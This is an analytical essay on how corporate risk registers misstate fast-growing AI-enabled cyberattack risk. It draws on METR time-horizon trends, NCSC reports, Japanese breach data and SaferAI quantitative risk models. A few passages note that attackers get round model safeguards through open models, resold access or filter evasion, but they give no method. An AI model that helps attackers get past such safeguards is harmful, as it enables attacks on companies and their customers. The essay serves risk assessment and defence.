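The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) wrote that in its original data the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By October, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, or just over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

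METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update's doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the invented row grew at that rate, it would reach 40% after a year.

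The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single estimate. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

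The pace of progress can also change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up 1.9-fold since that month, though METR was unsure why. For the invented row, suppose the doubling time was eight months until July and four months afterwards. The frequency would end the year at 19%, but an owner who had assumed eight months throughout would have expected 11%.

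New models arrive far more often than yearly reviews. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve, which would be a doubling in two months, but the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data therefore fit both a large jump and almost no change.

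Between 4 February and 8 May 2026, METR published results for six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, an average of one every two to three weeks. The models had been released earlier. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't evaluate every model. By May it was also warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A company that waits for outside measurements before changing a score will therefore always be somewhat behind, and sometimes it will get no measurement at all.

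Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, show how much can change between two yearly reviews. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March, while humans could solve all of its environments. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a risk owner had correctly written in April that AI could not do this kind of reasoning, the entry would have been badly wrong before the next January review.

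Test scores can still exaggerate what models achieve in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, estimated from a general index of benchmark scores, with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. METR partly agrees, since its tasks are self-contained with clear success criteria and it has found that AI systems do worse on messier ones. An attack on a real network is messy in some ways, but an attacker can try thousands of targets and needs only a few attempts to succeed, so low reliability is less of a handicap than in ordinary work.

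### What has happened to attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages in which AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses, intended for security teams testing their own defences. The NCSC blamed the combination of these packages with cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models, writes Alexander Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The phrase "a marked rise" gives no number from which to calculate a doubling time.

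Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. In October 2026, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission published preliminary figures for the first time. It received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September.

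That works out at about 52 reports a day in early October, compared with 10 a day in September and 3.4 a day in the previous fiscal year (1,256 in total). The count was fairly flat in the spring, rose from July and then increased fivefold within weeks. This looks much more like the sudden jump in the table than steady doubling.

The Japanese figures don't isolate AI's effect. The commission counts reports, and many companies may report after an attack on a single cloud provider. The headline of Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such cases are a growing part of the problem. Some of October's reports could also concern intrusions that happened long before companies discovered them. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total would be higher. Nippon.com's staff write that many of the breaches probably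 involved AI tools, but they give no share.

### From better models to more harm

METR's chart doesn't measure how often companies lose money. To relate the chart to the row's frequency, we can split that frequency into the number of serious attempts a year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The invented company might face 0.8 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, which gives the 4%.

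Better AI can raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. If each doubles every eight months, the frequency doubles every four. But the company can offset this growth with faster repairs. If attempts rise eightfold to 6.4 a year while repairs cut the success rate to 1%, the frequency is 6.4% a year and the row stays in band 2.

Safeguards mainly affect the number of attempts. A developer can train its model to refuse to help with attacks, or can limit who has access. This slows some attackers, though the NCSC describes two ways around it: cheap open models and resold access. Attackers' choices matter too, since a criminal who can already make a living from easy targets may not bother with harder ones. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

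Defenders use the same technology. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Officials said then that flaws were turning up much faster but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true because they are about different things, but a risk owner who read only the first would probably have left the 4% unchanged.

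The NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term. Its technology chief for architecture, David Chismon, said that ideas for autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Another NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, although they can still do much with it.

The strongest evidence against an alarmingly short doubling time is the agency's finding that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools exploited known kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily. Attackers' success rate against a company with few forgotten passwords and unpatched systems might barely change even as attempts multiply. At a careless company, the same tools can find within minutes a mistake that nobody had noticed for years. Two companies that both wrote 4%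 in January could therefore face very different risks by December.

It is uncertain how long that reassurance will last, because it covers attacks only up to November. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, had found that two models could solve its hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Good practice used to allow more time for fixes, so a company that changes nothing could now fall short of it.

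Four months is therefore a reasonable stress test for the invented row, though the evidence does not support it as a forecast. Capability has been doubling about every four months, but losses also depend on decisions by developers, defenders and criminals. In Japan, there were few reports of harm in the spring, then many in a short time.

### Why past records mislead

Curtis and Carey warned risk owners to check whether old data is still relevant. Suppose the head of security takes the 4% from last year's average incident rate across the industry, and that the frequency was already doubling every four months. The average over the past year would then be only 42% of the current frequency. The true figure would be 9.5% on the day of the review and 76% by the next review. At 76%, the risk would be in band 5, with a score of 15 and a red cell, while the register still showed 4% and amber. A five-year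 average would be only about a tenth of the current frequency.

The company's own experience is little help in correcting the score. Even in the year when its risk rises eightfold, the chance that it suffers no such attack is about 87%, against 96% if the risk had stayed at 4%. A year without an attack is likely in both cases, so it provides almost no evidence of which one is true. Correcting the score from the company's own losses could take years.

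Past frequencies can also reflect protection that nobody recorded. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes part of the rise in cyberattacks in Japan to AI removing the language barrier that had made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. The barrier had worked like a control, but it probably would not have appeared on a register, so a review of controls would have missed its disappearance.

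More data does not fix a stale score when the process that produced the data has changed. A risk owner needs recent evidence, such as tests of current models and this month's attempted intrusions, and must judge how much each piece should change the estimate. Experts offer limited help with that judgement. Ziosi and colleagues say that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

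### One release, many rows

A register scores each risk separately, but a new model can change many of them on the same day. The invented company might have separate rows for risks such as the AI attack, fraud by cloned voices, a break-in at a payroll supplier and theft of customer data. One model that is better at writing, imitating and hacking would raise all of these risks. The model is a common cause, a single event that makes several losses more likely together.

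Even correct scores would not show this. Suppose the company has ten such rows, each at 4% a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that three or more occur in the same year is about 0.6%. Now suppose attackers have a one-in-four chance of getting a much stronger model at the start of the year. Every row is at 10% if they get it and 2% if they don't. Each row still averages 4%, so the register looks the same, but the chance of three or more losses in one year roughly triples, to about 1.8%. The average number of losses is the same in both cases, but losses cluster more often in the second.

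The matrix has no place to record that connection, which also affects the treatment plans. Each owner may have promised a reasonable response, such as faster fixes or extra checks on payments, yet all ten plans could need the same few security staff in the same week. Smaller companies would have the most trouble with this. In *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024), several members of an expert panel already doubted that smaller firms had the people or money to manage AI risks at all.

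Incidents also cluster across companies. Xinhua reports that within three days at the end of October, possible leaks came to light at a life insurer, a discount retailer, a video game publisher, a university hospital, a restaurant chain and an airline, among others. It is unknown whether one tool or supplier connected them. Even so, a company that plans to rely on outside specialists after an attack should allow for other companies needing them at the same time.

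## Can the register be repaired?

Risk specialists have proposed many repairs to the register, and several would improve the AI-attack row. The simplest changes only the date of the next review.

### Reviewing when a model comes out

Suppose again that the true frequency starts at 4% a year and doubles every four months, and that the head of security finds the correct figure at each review. The table shows how far the register understates the risk between reviews.

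| Review interval | Understatement just before the next review | Average understatement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

Quarterly review removes most of the error, and monthly review removes little more. But the row would still be amber at every review that year, so the company would also have to change its rule that only red risks go to the board.

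Reviewing the register after each major model release handles sudden jumps better than reviewing it on a fixed schedule. If the frequency jumps eightfold after two months, a yearly review leaves the old figure in place for ten more months and a quarterly review for one. A review prompted by the release could correct it within days. But the company has to decide in advance which releases count. At the rate METR published results in the spring of 2026, it would face more than twenty reviews a year for every AI row.

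A company that reviewed its risk register only when new models were released could have missed the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported, because no single release marked its start. Such a company would also need a quarterly review.

### A column for speed

Some organisations record how fast a risk takes effect. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* lists velocity alongside impact and likelihood. Curtis and Carey recommend knowing the speed of onset when planning a response. This is sensible because a company can't improvise a response to an attack that stops its systems in minutes.

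Adding speed to the score can push a small risk above a much larger one. Suppose the invented company multiplies likelihood, impact and speed, each rated from 1 to 5. The AI-attack row gets 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. A second row covers a rival product that has a 50% chance of costing the company $20m, but takes more than a year to do so. It gets 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. The AI attack now ranks higher, although its expected loss is $0.2m and the rival product's is $10m.

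Multiplying the score by a speed rating repeats the ordinal-scale error with a third scale. A speed rating of 5 means only that onset is faster than at 4, yet it multiplies the score by five. If fast onset makes the loss bigger, the extra loss belongs in the impact estimate. Krisper makes the same objection to failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies ordinal ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

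Wolters Kluwer (2021), a software and information company, describes two other formulas in use. One adds speed to likelihood and multiplies the sum by impact. This gives the AI attack 21 and the rival product 20, which is still the wrong order. The other multiplies likelihood by impact and then adds a speed rating of 1 to 3. This gives 9 and 17, which is the right order, but mainly because speed can hardly affect the result.

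None of these columns records how fast the likelihood is growing. A new column could express this in months, such as "expected to pass 10% in about five months". The owner of the AI-attack row would then have a reason to review it in June, though the estimate would be only as accurate as the assumed doubling time.

### Logarithmic scales

On a logarithmic scale, each band covers values a fixed number of times higher than the last. The company's impact bands already rise tenfold at each step, so only its likelihood bands need to change. The new bands might be under 0.01% a year, 0.01 to 0.1%, 0.1 to 1%, 1 to 10%, and 10 to 100%.

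The new scale helps most with rare disasters. If the 0.01% risk of losing over $100m doubled every four months, it would move up a band after about 13 months and again after about 27. On the old scale, it would stay in the lowest band for 30 months.

Tenfold steps also make adding band numbers fairly safe. If two rows' totals differ by two or more, the row with the higher total has the larger expected loss, as long as neither row is in an open-ended band. If the totals differ by only one, the row with the lower total can have the larger expected loss. Risk A, for example, still scores one point more than risk B, but B's expected loss is seven times larger.

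Tenfold bands are coarse. BCS, the British professional body for computing, notes that losses of $12,000 and $95,000 fall into the same band. The AI-attack row would move up once, after 5.3 months, and then stay there for more than a year while the frequency of attacks rose tenfold. If the bands doubled at each step, the row would move up every four months, but covering 0.01% to 100% would take fourteen bands. Curtis and Carey think even ten bands imply more precision than a judgement-based rating can support.

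### Ranges instead of a single cell

A single cell also hides how unsure the owner is. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, reviewed ways of showing this uncertainty on a chart with continuous scales. One is to draw a box around the area where the analyst believes the risk lies. Another is to draw a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual loss with, say, 90% probability. Goerlandt and Reniers warn that the average loss on its own can mislead badly when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

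Suppose the head of security thinks that by December the frequency of AI attacks could be anywhere from 4%, if nothing changes, to 32%, if it doubles every four months. The loss from one attack could be anywhere from $0.5m to $50m. On the company's matrix, these ranges form a box that runs from a green cell scoring 4 to a red one scoring 16. The box gives the directors a fairer picture than a single cell, but the company's rules base the action on one colour, and the box contains three. Using the worst corner would turn many rows of the register red, and using the middle would put the risk back in a single cell.

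### A survey that replaced cells with distributions

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to rate AI risks this way. It comes from the team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. The team surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

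Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each type of risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the results, defines catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100bn or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy. Each risk therefore fills a whole row of MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Heatmap*, with a lighter or darker shade for each level.

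These were the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

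The averages are almost identical, so an ordinary register would rank the five risks equally. But the chance of catastrophe ranges from about 13% to more than 21%, which only the full distribution shows. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* shows the same results with each risk as a single point, which loses much of this detail.

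The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They then repeated the exercise, assuming that organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. Four other risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

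Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and specialists often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, where they have few past events to go on. The scale also has a gap, since a $50bn loss falls between the ranges for "severe" and "catastrophic".

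A company can copy the survey's format but not its numbers, because they concern harm to the whole world over five years. The survey also goes out of date quickly. Seven months passed between its last round and publication in June 2026, and a risk that doubled every four months would have grown 3.4-fold in that time.

### A column for the strength of the evidence

Two rows in a risk register can both show a 4% likelihood when one is based on thousands of insurance claims and the other on a guess. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has long argued that a risk description should make that difference visible. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) adds ratings to the risk matrix for the strength of knowledge behind each entry. In a 2019 talk, *Representing and expressing uncertainties and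 risk in a scientific context*, Aven said that the probability of harm must be small enough and the knowledge supporting that probability must be strong enough.

In 2009, Flage and Aven proposed the usual scheme for rating strength of knowledge. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and analysts understand the process well enough to predict it. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails, and medium in between.

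The AI-attack row fails on every count. Its rating assumes that next year's attackers will resemble last year's and uses data from attackers with weaker tools. Experts disagree about the pace of change, and the company has no model that predicts attacks. Some analysts move a risk up one category when the knowledge behind it is medium or weak. Under that rule, the row turns from amber to red in January and goes to the board, eleven months before it would even reach a score of 12 under frequent review.

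The column would move almost every AI risk to a higher colour, so it would separate AI risks from warehouse fires but would not help directors choose among ten AI risks. Risk owners could also avoid the higher colour by rating their own knowledge as strong.

People can also disagree about the rating itself. Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, described a case with sound assumptions and expert agreement, but no data and poor models. One assessor could reasonably call the knowledge weak and another medium. Flage and Aven answered with a stricter rule, under which one weak element makes the whole rating weak. Goerlandt and Reniers objected that an analyst with strong data could then lower the rating just by adding a crude model. They had earlier suggested rating each kind of evidence separately, once for likelihood and once for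 impact. This would suit the invented company, which knows much more about the cost of a shutdown than about the chance of one.

Even official assessments often omit such a rating. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, found none in the list of national threats that Denmark's emergency agency publishes for other organisations. Experts' views were firmer on frequent events such as storms and more speculative on terrorism or nuclear accidents, and Taarup concluded that without a rating, readers could give some threats too much or too little weight. With one, they would at least know which judgements were more speculative, although Thekdi and Aven (2023), in *Understanding the implications of low knowledge and high uncertainty in risk studies*, note that people can question even excellent analysis when knowledge is low.

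### Grouping rows that share a cause

A company can link the risks in its register that a single stronger model would increase together. Curtis and Carey suggest tools for this, including a table that marks which risks affect one another. Another is the bow-tie diagram, which puts an event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

The company with ten AI rows, for example, could add a parent row, "attackers get a much stronger model", with the one-in-four chance assumed earlier. The chance of three or more losses in one year is about 7% if that happens and under 0.1% if it doesn't. Directors could then ask whether the security team could handle three incidents at once, which ten separate amber cells would not prompt them to ask. News about the model would also lead the company to review all ten rows together.

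However, grouping needs more estimates, and they are harder to make. Somebody has to judge the one-in-four chance and how much each row would rise. Even the MIT survey did not ask for joint probabilities, so Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the 18 figures into a probability of at least one catastrophe.

### Replacing judgement with observable criteria

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), a paper from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, breaks likelihood and impact into 64 factors that a company can check. The factors fall into seven categories, such as data, security and suppliers. For instance, instead of estimating the chance of a biased decision, a team would check whether anyone has tested the system for bias and how often biased decisions have occurred before.

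As a rule of thumb, each rating starts at 1 and rises by one for every factor that applies. In the paper's example, a data leak has an impact of 4 because the system's data is very sensitive, is very valuable and covers many users. The suggested score is likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5), with all three rated from 1 to 5.

An auditor can check the recorded factor ratings, and a team can compare past ratings with what later happened. The formula is much weaker because it still multiplies ordinal ratings, and a control rated 5 reduces any risk to zero, however severe. The formula also gives every factor equal weight unless the assessor adjusts it.

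Murphy and Matthews argue that checking current characteristics avoids relying on outdated history. That works for changes in a company's own AI system, but the AI-attack row depends on someone else's system. Their examples of likelihood factors for security are the size of the attack surface (all the points an attacker could try) and the frequency of past incidents. Neither changes on the day a rival or criminal gets a better model, and incidents rise only after attacks begin.

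Nobody has tested the method. Murphy and Matthews write that it still needs trials in real organisations to show whether it reduces incidents or improves decisions. They cite research showing that people judge probabilities better when they break a question into parts, but that research did not use the method's 64 factors.

### Better evidence, or the same guess more often

All these repairs depend on the quality of the estimate. Suppose the head of security reviews the AI-attack row every two months but has no new evidence, and writes 4% each time. By December the register is wrong by a factor of eight, as it would be with a yearly review, and the recent review date makes the figure look more trustworthy. This could easily happen, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Murphy and Matthews list this bias, called anchoring, among the main problems in AI risk assessment.

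Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods wherever possible, but admits that feedback on their estimates also arrives late. The company's own losses would reveal errors in the AI-attack row too slowly, so frequent reviews are worthwhile only if they use outside evidence, such as an indicator tied to an agreed action.

There is still a good case for keeping the register. Curtis and Carey point out that employees without statistical training understand ratings on simple scales. They suggest using these ratings to screen all risks first, then analyzing the most important ones numerically where possible. Directors also read the register already, and they might not have time for a separate technical report on AI.

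Luttenton and colleagues describe a fictional director who has thirty minutes to read a heat map, a list of 25 top risks and a vague paragraph on risk appetite. She wants to know what has changed since last quarter, what matters most and what management wants from the board. She can't learn any of this from the invented company's row, with its score of 6. She could learn all three if the same space read "4% in January, 11% in July; weak evidence; shares a cause with nine other risks; approve money for faster software fixes".

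## Can likelihood be modelled from what AI systems can do?

A director who reads "4% in January, 11% in July" will probably ask where the 11% came from. So far the only answer is an assumed doubling time, which doesn't explain why the likelihood rose. The same doubling time would also apply to a company that fixes its software within hours and one that takes months.

Quantitative risk modelling can give a better answer. An analyst splits a risk into the steps that lead to harm, estimates a probability for each step, and revises it when evidence about that step changes. Engineers have assessed nuclear plants and spacecraft this way for decades. Ziosi and colleagues say that such techniques have so far had comparatively limited use on frontier AI.

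### From a scenario to a number

The fullest account of the method comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate yearly risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes.

The analyst first chooses a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of scenarios that are realistic, have been common in the past or are likely to change with AI. For the invented company, the scenario could be a criminal group that breaks in through an unpatched flaw and demands a ransom.

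The next step is to split the attack into stages that must all succeed. Three are enough here: the attackers find an unpatched flaw in a system they can reach, use it to get in, and spread to systems whose loss would cost about $5m. Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, so the chance of getting in applies only to attackers who have already found a flaw. Using more stages gives the analyst more points at which to use evidence. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts may picture different attacks when they estimate very narrow stages, and that a long list of stages can leave out routes that a broader question would have covered.

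The analyst then uses mostly past incidents to set a baseline for attackers who get little or no help from AI. Old records suit this purpose, although they were a poor guide to the current risk. Suppose records from the company and its industry suggest two attempts a year, including less serious ones, with a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw, a 0.2 chance of getting in and a 0.2 chance of spreading. The yearly frequency is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the same 4% that the head of security wrote in January.

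To account for AI, the analyst picks an indicator for each number, usually the result on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and asks experts how much a given result would change that number. A computer simulation then combines all the estimates and their uncertainties.

The table leaves out the uncertainties and follows the row through one invented year.

| What the company learns | Number that changes | Frequency per year |
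|---|---|---|
| January estimate | none | 4% |
| Automated tools let attackers try more targets | Attempts: 2 to 4 | 8% |
| A new AI model is much better at exploiting known flaws | Getting in: 0.2 to 0.4 | 16% |
| The company starts installing urgent fixes within hours | Finding a flaw: 0.5 to 0.2 | 6.4% |

On the risk matrix, the rise from 4% to 16% would take the score from 6 to 9, and the row would stay amber. In the staged model, directors can see that the frequency has quadrupled and which two numbers caused it. They can also see the value of a control, such as the faster fixes, which save about $0.48m a year on average at $5m an attack. Because the stages multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, so the company should look for the stage that is cheapest to halve.

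A developer can add a stage to the same structure for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI model's safeguards. SaferAI's cyber risk models leave this stage out and assume that attackers have full access, because determined attackers can currently get round most safeguards.

### Turning a test score into a probability

The hard part is estimating how much a new AI model raises the probability of a stage, for example whether it goes from 0.2 to 0.4 or only to 0.25. Analysts rarely have a direct measurement, so they rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of this method on a single stage, the chance that a cybercrime group attacking a large corporation creates and deploys working malware. Professional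 forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with the others and then revised it. They put the chance of success at 30 to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

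Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded answers from two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had just 15 minutes per puzzle, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

The two discussion groups disagreed about the fourth puzzle, with final estimates of 55 to 60% in one and 33% in the other. The group with the higher estimates argued that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. The group with the lower estimate replied that competition puzzles are isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use AI models well for it.

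The invented company's directors could approve faster fixes without settling this disagreement. If the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 0.2 in the same proportions, it becomes about 0.47 on the higher estimate and 0.26 on the lower. With four attempts a year, the yearly frequency is 19% or 11%. Both figures are well above 4% and fall in the same likelihood band.

### Nine cyber risk models

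SaferAI then applied the full method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. It links the numbers in each risk model to Cybench or to BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

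The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the work is slow, they estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI capability, 50 estimates in all, and then revise them after a discussion. Every estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, although AI was assumed to help the attackers, and another gave the same answer at all five levels.

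For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. A human expert then checked for implausible values.

The estimates suggest that the best AI models of October 2025 raised expected yearly losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Estimated losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across all scenarios. Successful ransomware attacks rose sharply against small companies but only modestly against large ones.

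The simulated experts showed a weakness in the two scenarios where risk fell, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. They sometimes reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average, so part of the fall probably comes from the method.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk in the small-business scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of unbounded quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the humans are closer to the truth, the simulated experts' results for the other eight scenarios are too low.

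Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, though they think the results can help rank risks. The figures are also worldwide losses for each type of attack, so a single company could at most apply the proportional change to its own baseline.

### Updating the estimate when evidence arrives

The SaferAI risk models are simple Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities influence others. When someone enters new evidence at one node, software recalculates the probabilities at the connected nodes. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend these networks over heat maps, which they consider too coarse to track small changes in AI capability.

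Expert opinion can be combined with data by counting the opinion as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose the head of security treats an estimated 0.2 chance of an attacker getting in as equivalent to ten attempts, two of them successful. The company then hires testers, who use the new AI model against a copy of its systems and get in four times out of five. Together, these give six successes in 15 attempts, or 0.4. If the old estimate had counted as 100 attempts, the same test would have moved it only to 0.23. Giving the old estimate a small weight is easier to defend here because it describes attackers with weaker tools, although the hired testers may be more skilled than most criminals.

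A network can also link the company's ten AI rows, which share a cause. Each has a 10% chance of a loss if attackers get the stronger AI model and a 2% chance otherwise. If one row suffers a loss, the chance that attackers have the stronger model rises from the assumed 25% to 62.5% (0.25 × 0.10 ÷ 0.04). The chance of a loss on each of the other nine rows then rises from 4% to 7%. An ordinary register would still show 4% for those nine rows.

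Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with phishing. The evidence they collected includes an experiment in which an almost fully automated system got 54% of its targets to click on a link. Human experts did about as well, while the rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12%. This result could inform a node for how convincing AI-written messages are, but they did not fit a working network to the evidence. They caution that security companies may overstate threats in their reports to increase sales, and that someone must keep reviewing the diagram itself as well as the numbers in it.

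### Methods from nuclear power and spaceflight

Each of these risk models covers only the attack its builders chose. SaferAI favoured attacks that have been common before, and Murray and colleagues say that a wholly new kind of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. A company that modelled ransomware carefully could still suffer its largest loss from something it had not listed.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this problem. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core. The method normally depends on known failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. Modern AI systems don't divide into parts like these, and their behaviour can change with each release.

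The adapted method therefore begins with a long checklist of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. For each item, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same. They then trace the steps from the AI system to the harm and estimate how likely each step is. For example, if testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, that would be partial evidence of how likely a user is to evade the safeguards.

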